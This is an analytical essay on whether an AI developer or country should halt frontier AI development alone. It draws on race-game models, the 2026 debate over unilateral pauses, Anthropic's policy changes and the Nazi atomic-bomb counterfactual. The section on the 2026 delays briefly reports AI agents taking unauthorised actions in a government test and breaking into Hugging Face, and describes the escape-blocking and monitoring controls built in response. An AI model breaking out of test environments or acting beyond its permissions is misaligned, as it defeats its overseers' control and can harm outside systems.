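In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races while it is behind, but a leader with a small lead may slow down or pause until the follower catches up. Both then move at the speed of safety research. The leader gives up its lead to end the race. The follower adds no danger by catching up, because in this model the danger comes only from the most advanced AI.

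In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard is 0.9 and the leader is slightly ahead. If the leader waits and the follower then keeps racing, the leader's expected profits are about 1.5 percent lower than if it had raced from the start. If the follower joins the leader in pacing, the leader's expected profits are about 7 percent higher. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks the follower is more than about 17 percent likely to cooperate once they are level.

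If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader prefers to race, because pausing until safety catches up would mean a long period of danger and lost growth. That is a problem for anyone who wants to delay a halt until the last moment, when the companies may have too little to gain from it.

The paper deals with profit-maximising companies, though it suggests the results might also apply to the United States and China. A company that loses its lead still earns money, but a government that sets d close to 1 would see much more danger in a tie, particularly if it feared that the rival would pull ahead instead of slowing down.

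### Hidden progress and slow detection

Companies often develop models internally long before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a company can see its rival's new capabilities, one company can race secretly while the other keeps pacing, and gain a lead that the other can't erase by the time it notices. At intermediate hazards, companies keep pacing only if the delay is short enough.

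The less dangerous the technology, the shorter that delay has to be. With the same values of α, β and g and a discount rate of 3, the formula allows a delay of about 0.61 of the model's time units if the hazard is a constant 0.9, but only 0.27 if it is 0.75. This is an argument for the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, since an outsider who can see unreleased models shortens the delay. A company might benefit from accepting this scrutiny even before its rivals do.

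*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier paper, models something closer to a true unilateral halt. A company that stops can't restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. The danger comes from building stronger AI, so it disappears once both have stopped. If there is no delay, the companies stop at a definite point, though competition may push them well beyond where a monopolist would have stopped. If delays are long enough, they may keep racing until a disaster happens, because a company that stopped would fall too far behind before its rival responded.

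Faster detection doesn't always help. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that fear their rival is a type that will never stop. In one example, each thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop:

1. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 time units on average, the companies can still stop together on an agreed date. Waiting to check on the other would mean racing for too long.
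2. If news takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, that agreement breaks down. Each company would rather keep going until it sees proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops.
3. If news takes less than about 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow quickly.

The companies need so little trust only because the technology in the example is extremely dangerous. But the middle case would matter for a real halt too, because monitoring can be good enough to make each side wait for proof but too slow to reward whoever goes first.

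A developer risks less by stopping first if its halt is conditional rather than permanent, because it can resume. However, its rival also learns less from a conditional halt, because a developer that meant to resume anyway could make the same announcement.

### Threatening a rival that carries on

A government that halts can do more to influence a rival than set an example. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Countries would deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that tried. They would begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

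If the threat worked, the leader could stop without letting the follower overtake it. But better security could make sabotage and hacking ineffective, leaving missile strikes as the only option. A country might also attack because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden model. Better algorithms and chips would eventually reduce the need for large data centres, which are the easiest targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might slow development for a while, but are unsure whether that is worth the danger of nuclear escalation.

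They prefer cooperation and warn that racing can create the rival it is meant to defeat, because announcing a race gives an opponent a reason to join and makes that opponent less likely to believe that restraint is possible. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. This is the hardest case for a unilateral halt, although they regard such certainty as unrealistic.

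### What the models cannot settle

None of these models can predict what a particular government will do, because the payoffs are assumptions. One assumption is how much worse a catastrophe would be than a foreign victory, and changing it alone can change a model's result from a race to a mutual pause. Surveys can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they can't establish how much worse it would be.

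Governments also act on the danger they perceive, which may differ between them. Suppose American and Chinese leaders both think disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good. If American leaders put the chance of disaster at 20 percent, they should want to stop as long as China does. If Chinese leaders put it at 5 percent, they should race even after America has stopped. American leaders would believe they were in a coordination game, but China would have the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing evidence of danger might then influence China more than a promise of restraint.

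Most of the models treat a country as one rational player. Roussel and colleagues note that American leaders must also win elections every four years, which may favour policies that don't serve the country in the long run. A company might oppose a halt that its government wanted, or keep working in secret. Their model also ends when one country develops superintelligence. It has only two players, and they expect that adding more would leave less room for a rational pause.

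### How China might respond

The public evidence about China's intentions is mixed, and most of it concerns international cooperation in general. In 2023, China and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. According to the forum post on the prisoner's dilemma, President Xi Jinping has since given a speech that mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a February 2025 article in which Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, argued that the United States and China could keep AI under control if they worked together.

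Such statements show that Chinese leaders know of the danger, but not how much national power they would give up to reduce it. Beijing's reply to Amodei's December post leaves this equally unclear, because it supported global governance, which could mean anything from shared safety standards to a treaty that stops development.

Beijing was much more hostile to Amodei's September essay, which combined a slowdown with export controls. A Chinese official could easily read that combination as a plan to slow down while preserving the American lead. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" would support that reading.

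Export controls lengthen the time China needs to catch up, so they make it safer for the United States to stop. But they also make a US offer of restraint look like containment, which may make China less willing to join. Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for verified limits on Chinese development, but it would then have less protection if China cheated.

Analysts disagree about whether China is racing towards AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither Chinese public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the claim that it is. They add that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between countries and that many developers published their models' weights. A government in an all-out race would probably have kept more of this work secret.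 Krueger goes further, arguing that China is keener than the United States to slow down.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, drew the opposite conclusion. Roussel and colleagues report that it cited Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who in 2025 announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Wu's plan is good evidence that a large Chinese developer would continue unless its government intervened. It is weaker evidence of what the government would do, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's study is too old to settle that question for 2026. Chinese companies have since released models that trail the American frontier by only months. This shows that they can compete, but they could have made similar progress whether Beijing wanted supremacy or was just letting them pursue profit.

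Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause" is therefore plausible for the first months of an American halt. Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to continue, and their government would have little reason to stop them while they were still behind. Amodei hopes that China might eventually restrain its own developers because AI threatens the Communist Party's rule, a motive that doesn't depend on an American example.

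Continued Chinese progress after a halt, however, would not prove that China intended to race forever. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the follower races until it catches up, then slows down. Until that point, a follower that meant to cooperate would behave the same way as one that meant to overtake. The American government would therefore have to give up its lead to learn which kind of rival it had, and it would never learn this if it resumed development at the first sign of Chinese progress.

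## When a single company stops

A company that halts alone has less time than a country before its rivals catch up. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A halt by one company might therefore slow the whole field a little, or only change which company leads.

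### What rivals gain and lose

Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of the next one and stops for a year. The next company catches up after about two months and keeps going, so the world reaches each new level of capability about two months later than it would have. The other ten months change only which company gets there first. If the company that stops is in second or third place, the frontier hardly slows.

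That estimate assumes that rivals continue at the same speed. A halt could slow them, because they would have fewer new ideas to copy and one fewer competitor to chase. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Anthropic for this, arguing that its race towards superintelligence leads others to race too.

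A halt could also speed up rivals. Customers who want the most capable model would switch to them, and researchers who want to build stronger models could join them. Rivals might gain computing power too. A commenter under the forum post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* says that xAI sells a large part of its computing power to Anthropic. If Anthropic no longer needed it, xAI could use it or lease it to another developer.

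How much of this happens depends on what the company does during the halt. If it keeps selling its models and moves its researchers to alignment and products, as Irving proposes, it still has work for its staff and chips. If it closes, its rivals can hire all of its staff and acquire all of its chips.

Companies worry about losing customers. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers defect. Investors may be less of an obstacle. Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced a six-week delay on November 30, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), whereas analysts in the short story *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* predict that a pause will wipe 50 to 70 percent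 off the company's value. But Anthropic was still selling its existing models and doing research, so the rise is poor evidence of how investors would treat a complete halt.

Amodei also fears losing influence. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

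A company that halted might attract fewer job candidates and so have less of this influence. But Amodei concedes that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the argument that Anthropic has to stay in front. A halt is also a practice that candidates could mention to the halted company's rivals.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

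Most of the recent argument is about Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA*, which appeared around the start of November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes its definition of "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". In Alexander's account, SURA makes three demands:

- AI companies that take alignment seriously must stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.
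- Employees of those companies who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their employer is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others to carry on.

Alexander adds that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". His own first choice is a pause that includes everyone, governments among them. His second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves, which he calls Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, breaks it into four steps:

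1. The safety-minded companies race now, to widen their lead over everyone else as much as possible.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

Alexander argues that the two plans need different preparations. A global pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and verification technology. Plan C needs companies that are far ahead and run by people who care about alignment. If those companies stop now, or if their most worried employees resign, nobody is left to carry out the late pause. Since a global pause will probably not happen, he thinks SURA gives up much of the chance of success.

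Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point and agrees that, overall, many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. He disagrees about the effect of adding a little more pressure to stop. An extreme version of SURA could damage Plan C, but he expects reasonable versions to help both plans.

The pause under Plan C can last only until the best company outside it catches up, so its length depends on who joins. If every leading American company took part, the outsiders would be Chinese, and Amodei's estimate suggests a pause of six to 12 months at most, before allowing for slower diffusion. If one strong American company stayed out, the pause would last only as long as that company's lag, perhaps two or three months. Alexander's plan therefore needs the agreement of companies that he might not call safety-minded.

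### Is the fallback just racing?

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, compares Plan C to a post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wants to race for dominance. He writes that the two plans are very different in tone but the same in practice. In both, people who think of themselves as the good guys start by building powerful AI as fast as they can.

Buterin's deeper objection draws on an essay Alexander wrote in the 2010s, which distinguished weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, from those that favour people who are right, such as logical argument. Buterin thinks racing belongs in the first group. Every company can tell itself that it is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, they all race at full speed.

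Alexander can fairly answer that Plan C, unlike an ordinary race, ends in a pause. But the racing adds to the danger straight away, while the pause is a promise by several competitors to stop when each has most to gain from continuing. They would also have to agree on when that moment had come. Buterin is right that until the pause, an outsider couldn't tell a company following Plan C from one that only wanted to win.

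Buterin and Alexander disagree partly about the rivals. Buterin says he sympathises with Chinese developers who publish their models' weights, and he dislikes a small group in one country controlling such an important technology. He therefore has less reason than Alexander to protect the leaders' advantage.

The blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, defends that advantage on economic grounds. Companies reduce the risk of AI through costly steps such as extra monitoring during training, or a delay whenever something looks dangerous. Only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused now, Decker argues, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

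Decker also thinks it is too early to stop, because he sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. Training each new model takes enormous resources, which he says rules out a program that improves itself within hours. He expects that a pause now will look as silly as OpenAI's decision in 2019 not to release GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse.

His claim about training costs is a good argument against a takeover within hours, but a weaker one against a dangerous year, especially since METR found that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress. His economic argument also supports some slowing down. A lead lets a company be more cautious only if the company eventually gives up some of that lead, and delays are among the sacrifices he recommends.

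Decker also says nobody will ever know for certain that alignment has been solved, so a pause that waits for a solution would never end. This counts against Alexander, because a late pause under Plan C has the same problem, except that an approaching rival would force it to end whether or not the AI was safe.

### Irving's conditional halt

In a reply published on November 3, Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea. In the version Irving defends, a company announces that it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller-scale capability research too. It invites other companies and countries to help strengthen its definition of a pause over time. If the others don't stop, it resumes training.

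Alexander might reply that a company could achieve the same thing while giving up less, by promising to pause if the others do. Irving disputes that such promises are easier to get. A company that makes one commits itself to acting later on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they will respond, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

Existing promises support his view so far. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* notes that both Altman and Hassabis have said they would stop if the others did. Amodei has said something similar. None of them has stopped, because each is waiting for the others to stop.

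Under Irving's plan, the company that halts must still eventually decide whether its rivals have followed, and a rival could claim to have stopped while continuing research under another name. But at least one company would have stopped in the meantime. A fixed end date would make the halt easier to sustain, since the company would know the most it could lose.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley supposes that AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only about 60 percent if a rival does. He concludes that stopping alone is a bad bet on those odds. But Anthropic might not finish first even if it carries on. The table uses Dearnaley's odds and assumes three evenly matched companies. It also assumes that a three-month halt would lower Anthropic's chance of finishing first to 20 percent, and that a halt by all three would lower the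 overall risk to 25 percent.

| What happens | Chance that Anthropic finishes first | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody halts | 33% | 33% |
| Anthropic stops for good and nobody follows | 0% | 40% |
| Anthropic stops for three months, nobody follows, and it resumes | 20% | 36% |
| Anthropic stops and the others follow | 33% | 25% |

With these numbers, a permanent stop lowers the risk only if the others are more than about 44 percent likely to follow. For the conditional three-month halt, the threshold is only about 24 percent, because it does less harm if the others don't follow. The calculation may be too favourable to the shorter halt, since rivals might be more likely to follow a company that had stopped for good. It also leaves out the harm of a rival winning safely, which most people would consider much smaller if the rival were another American company than if it were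 China.

Whether a 24 percent chance is realistic is a matter of judgement. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that a three-month halt that outsiders could verify would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind. As evidence, the post cites the response to an earlier decision by Anthropic. After the company held back Claude Mythos in April, Claudia Plattner, the president of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, called for a German AI safety institute, which the author had not thought likely before.

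Several commenters on the post were unconvinced. One thinks that a company can make such a gesture only once, and that the gesture is very unlikely to lead to a global pause. In this commenter's view, Anthropic would do better to keep gaining market share and use it to build relationships with governments. Another points out that Mythos had a specific, easily understood danger that Anthropic could partly fix. This commenter argues that halting over a vaguer fear, then restarting without much progress, might make the next warning less believable.

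That objection gives a company reason to time a halt carefully, for example after an incident that outsiders can understand, but it's less persuasive as a reason never to halt. A third commenter proposed waiting until researchers at more companies were worried, and the employees' letter in July suggests that many now are.

The AI Futures Project supports a similar sequence for the whole United States. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the country pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

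### Surrender, disarmament and doomsday devices

In a reply to Buterin, Alexander argued that people who fail to get a mutual agreement shouldn't then press the better side to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the four analogies he offered and suggests four others. Each set leaves out something the other includes.

| Analogy | Proposed by | What it assumes |
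|---|---|---|
| Democratic candidates drop out and Republicans win | Alexander | The better side's victory is not itself a disaster |
| Ukraine surrenders because war is evil | Alexander | Fighting on can protect the people who fight |
| One country gives up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs | Alexander | The weapons stay under their owner's control |
| Good people leave Twitter to bad people | Alexander | Staying adds little to the harm |
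| A militia plans to overthrow Mexico's government before drug cartels can, then restore democracy | Pace | The government can stop both groups |
| A country stockpiles nuclear weapons so that it can threaten human extinction before a worse country does | Pace | A third country can stop both, and either stockpile could kill everyone |
| A deadly social network tries to beat another one, promising to become safe after it wins | Pace | The better competitor's product is just as deadly until then |
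| A safety company starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one | Pace | The company is only slightly more careful than its competitor |

In all of Alexander's analogies, the danger lies mainly in who wins. A Democratic victory doesn't risk destroying the country the way a successful AI project might destroy its makers. The nuclear example is also weak because disarmament means giving up weapons a country already has, while a company that halts keeps its existing models. A closer match would be a country that stopped building new warheads but kept its old ones, and its enemies would have much less power over it than over a country that had disarmed.

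Pace's analogies include the danger the builder creates, but several make the choice too easy. In one, the Mexican government has already defeated the cartels when it must decide whether to reward or arrest the militia. In his nuclear example, too, the worse country's plan has already failed. Alexander worries about the case where nobody can stop the worse competitor. Pace's examples are more useful to a government with power over every developer than to a company without it.

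The doomsday company analogy comes closest to the choice an Anthropic employee faces. Its force depends on what "slightly smarter about safety" means. If the better company has a 38 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival has a 40 percent chance, an employee has little reason to stay for the sake of safety. If the figures are 5 and 40 percent, leaving could do real harm. The employee can't learn from an analogy which of these is closer to the truth.

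### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once made a promise that many people took as a commitment to stop even if other companies continued. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safety and security measures each required. If the models advanced faster than the measures, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

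Anthropic released version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, without that commitment. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could be "less safe". Anthropic can still pause, but its leaders decide whether to do so.

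Someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The writer said the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". Someone replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly called the policy binding more than a dozen times.

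Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, preferred an open retreat to a silent one and approved of another writer's summary that Anthropic had "stopped pretending to have red lines at which they will unilaterally pause". Anthropic's retreat is a warning for Plan C. Anthropic is one of the companies most likely to join a late pause, and it dropped its own pause commitment because competitors had not made similar ones. It did so well before Alexander would want the companies to stop.

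Amodei, who believes that AI can be built safely, made a new promise of sorts in November: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic's decision to stop would then depend on its own view of the danger, not on what its rivals do. But he gives no test for when that view would change, and the people who would have to change their minds run the company.

### The delays of 2026

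Five months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks anyway. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. OpenAI had earlier stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Both companies used the summer to tighten their controls. OpenAI installed monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It also said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. These measures address specific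 faults that the incidents exposed, so even a few weeks can be useful when a company knows what to fix.

The two pauses are weak evidence that competitors follow one another, because each company had just had its own incidents and had reason to stop whatever the other did. A commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher suggested that the employees' letter had worked, but wanted the next pause to come before anyone lost control. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

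The delay that Anthropic announced in November came closer to a voluntary halt. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment before training a new model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close.

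In Lifland's modelling, Anthropic's six-week pre-training delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one stage of building a model while the rest of its research continued. The company's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research would do more if the company kept up the practice throughout the period of rapid progress. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Both delays are much shorter than Häggström's estimate of 84 days.

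Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it had just finished pre-training a model and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. METR's staff inside the company could provide better evidence than either guess, if they are free to publish what they find.

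Competitors' behaviour so far supports neither the greatest hopes nor the greatest fears about a one-company halt. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos in April drew governments' attention, but rivals still developed similar abilities within months. By July, GPT-5.5 was ahead of Mythos on one of CAISI's hacking tests.

It is too early to see how rivals will respond to the November delay. Mowshowitz reported two days later that OpenAI also wanted to pace itself, and Dearnaley claims that OpenAI had already lost about as much time as the delay to safety problems this autumn. Dearnaley also suggests that Anthropic felt able to wait because American companies had made distillation harder and Chinese developers were, he thinks, starting to fall behind as a result. If so, a rapid Chinese recovery would make another delay harder to justify.

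## The German atomic bomb and the Hitler counterfactual

In 1941 nobody had an atomic bomb, and the Allies had to decide whether to build one without knowing how far Germany had got. Opponents of a one-sided halt cite this decision because Allied restraint might have let Hitler get the bomb first.

That would have been catastrophic. Hitler controlled most of Europe, was murdering people on an enormous scale and was already bombing cities. Even a few atomic bombs might have let him force Britain out of the war or prevent the Allied invasion of France. In the earlier formula, d, the harm of a rival's victory, would be close to 1, so even a small chance of a German bomb would have justified a great effort to avoid being second. The physicists who raised the alarm had reason to think the chance wasn't small.

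### Why physicists feared a German bomb

Scientists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus, in late 1938. Fission releases energy and neutrons that can split more nuclei, keeping a chain reaction going.

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian refugee physicist, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, explains that he later pushed for an American bomb because he believed the United States was racing Hitler. In the summer of 1939, Szilárd and his fellow refugee Edward Teller prepared a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign, since Roosevelt would take Einstein seriously.

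In the letter, Einstein (1939) warned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He added that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments. According to the Library of Congress (2020), Einstein also noted that the United States lacked good uranium ore, and indirectly asked for research money. An adviser took the letter to Roosevelt in October. The president reportedly replied that the point was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up" (Reed, 2020, *Piles of piles*).

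Germany had a head start in 1939. Physicists alerted two parts of the government in April, and in September the army took over the research and brought in Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. Roosevelt's new Uranium Committee got $6,000 for graphite and other supplies. Between the autumn of 1940 and the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American agencies committed only about $300,000.

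British scientists changed the American view of what was possible. In July 1941 a government committee known as MAUD concluded that about 25 pounds of a rare form of uranium could explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *MAUD Committee Report* also mentions Germany's efforts to obtain heavy water, which is useful in reactors. The committee doubted that heavy water would help anyone build a bomb quickly, but thought that its own approach would occur to "any capable physicist". Another reason for alarm, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, was that uranium research had occupied much of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin since the spring of 1940.

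Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research, briefed Roosevelt on the British findings on October 9, 1941. In November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised that fission bombs might become the dominant factor in warfare within a few years. Roosevelt approved the academy's recommendations.

### How the two programmes diverged

A country could make the explosive material in two ways. It could enrich uranium, which means separating out uranium-235, the form that splits easily and makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Or it could run a reactor, which turns some of the other uranium into plutonium. A reactor that uses natural uranium needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them.

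| Date | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 1939 | The army takes over uranium research | Roosevelt sets up a small committee |
| January 1941 | Walther Bothe wrongly rules out graphite as a moderator | Enrico Fermi's graphite experiments look promising |
| December 1941 | The army decides to cut its funding and give up control | Officials organise a full-scale programme |
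| June 1942 | Albert Speer, the armaments minister, approves only limited work | The army begins to take over the programme |
| December 1942 | No working reactor | Fermi's reactor sustains a chain reaction |
| April 1945 | Allied troops capture a reactor that has never sustained a chain reaction | The first bomb test is three months away |

The American atomic project began to overtake the German one in December 1941. On December 5, with the German army bogged down near Moscow and the war economy under strain, the head of army research told the uranium institutes that their work was justified only if a practical use in the foreseeable future was certain. The next day, American officials met to organise a much larger effort. On December 16, the German army decided to hand its project back to a civilian research council.

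Six months later, Heisenberg told Speer that Germany couldn't produce a bomb because nobody had a method for enriching uranium on a large scale. Speer paid for some construction, including a bunker for a big reactor in Berlin. Historians often treat this meeting as the moment Germany gave up the bomb, but *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* argues that it only confirmed the earlier decision.

German scientists kept working on reactors until the end of the war. Bombing drove Heisenberg's group from Berlin to southern Germany, where it rebuilt its largest experiment in a former wine cellar at Haigerloch. Allied troops captured the site on April 23, 1945, and dismantled the reactor the next day. Germany still hadn't achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Fermi had done in Chicago more than two years earlier.

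### Competing explanations of the German failure

After the war, the British interned ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. When Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he at first refused to believe that the weapon was nuclear. Weizsäcker suggested that the Germans had failed because the physicists hadn't wanted to succeed, but Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, said he didn't believe that.

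Their disagreement became a long dispute about whether Heisenberg had deliberately held the project back. The journalist Robert Jungk encouraged that idea by printing part of a letter from Heisenberg in a popular book, but he left out sentences in which Heisenberg backed away from any such claim. A simpler explanation is that Heisenberg thought a bomb would take too long. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), an account sympathetic to him, he had decided by 1941 that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years and was probably beyond Germany's enemies too. His disbelief at Farm Hall fits that explanation well. The same account describes him as happy with the outcome because it spared him a moral choice, but his relief doesn't show that he caused it.

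Other historians emphasise scientific mistakes. *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007) says that Heisenberg wrongly thought a bomb would need tons of uranium, which would have made enrichment look hopeless. Bothe's error led the programme to rule out using graphite reactors to make plutonium, so its reactor work depended on heavy water from a single plant in Norway. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, attacks on Norwegian production were so frequent that Abraham Esau, an administrator of the German programme, called them the "Norwegian National Sport".

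The project was also poorly organised. Heisenberg and Kurt Diebner, the army's nuclear expert, ran separate reactor groups until near the end of the war. Their rivalry seems to have been personal. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker quotes a British sketch of the Farm Hall prisoners, according to which all but one of the others disliked Diebner.

These explanations apply to different stages of the project. The sabotage and most of the bombing came after December 1941, so they help explain why Germany never finished a reactor but not why the army cut its support. The army did so because it wanted results soon and the scientists couldn't promise them. A better estimate of how much uranium a bomb needed might have changed what they told the army, though Germany would still have needed enormous factories that its war economy could hardly have supported. Moral reluctance is the weakest explanation,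 because the government never asked the physicists to build a bomb.

### Would Germany have had a bomb without the Manhattan Project?

Germany would almost certainly not have built an atomic bomb before its defeat in May 1945. The United States took three years and seven months to get from the meeting of December 6, 1941, to its first test on July 16, 1945. At that pace, a German programme that started when Heisenberg met Speer would have finished in January 1946, eight months after Germany surrendered. To finish before the surrender, Germany would have had to commit to building a bomb by October 1941.

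Even this is generous to Germany. The American programme cost nearly $2 billion, at least 15 times what the academy had estimated in 1941, and no enemy bombed its factories. A German plutonium programme would have had only a small chance of success. It might have produced a few bombs in 1944 if it had started around mid-1940, but that was a year before even the MAUD committee concluded that a bomb was practical.

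The answer also depends on whether American restraint would have changed what Germany did. It probably wouldn't have, because German leaders weren't responding to the American programme. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found very little published on the subject, but cites the recorded Farm Hall conversations. In them Walther Gerlach, the last head of the German programme, said that the Germans had known nothing of their enemies' uranium work. If he was right, Germany wasn't copying American research, so an American halt would neither have slowed it down nor given it a reason to hurry. The rival's chance of finishing first, q in the earlier formula, would have been close to zero with or without the halt.

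The Allies could have bombed and sabotaged German research without building a bomb of their own, so their attacks on heavy water don't support the case for the Manhattan Project either.

The lack of an American bomb wouldn't have prolonged the war in Europe or given Germany more time, because Germany surrendered before any bomb was ready. For the Nazi state to survive, something else would have had to go differently, such as a Soviet collapse in 1941 or a negotiated peace.

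If the Nazi state had survived, a German bomb would have become much more likely. German officials gave up on the bomb because they expected it to come too late for the war, and that reason would no longer have applied in a long peace. With several years, capable physicists and the resources of occupied Europe, Germany could plausibly have built one by the early 1950s. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, though with much help from espionage.

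The United States might still have been able to wait for signs of a serious German effort before starting its own, but it would have needed good warning. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, notes that experts had expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 at the earliest, almost four years after it appeared. A similar mistake about a surviving Nazi Germany could have left Hitler as the only leader with the bomb. The Hitler argument is therefore best understood as a case for insurance against a long war or a Nazi victory, since nobody could rule out either in the autumn of 1941.

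### What the Allies could have known

No intelligence service could have told Roosevelt in October 1941 that Germany had decided against a bomb, because the German army didn't cut its support until December. The visible evidence suggested that Germany was pursuing one, since it had discovered fission, secured uranium, sought heavy water and put excellent physicists to work. The MAUD committee had also advised that any capable scientist could work out the physics, so it was reasonable to expect the Germans to work it out too.

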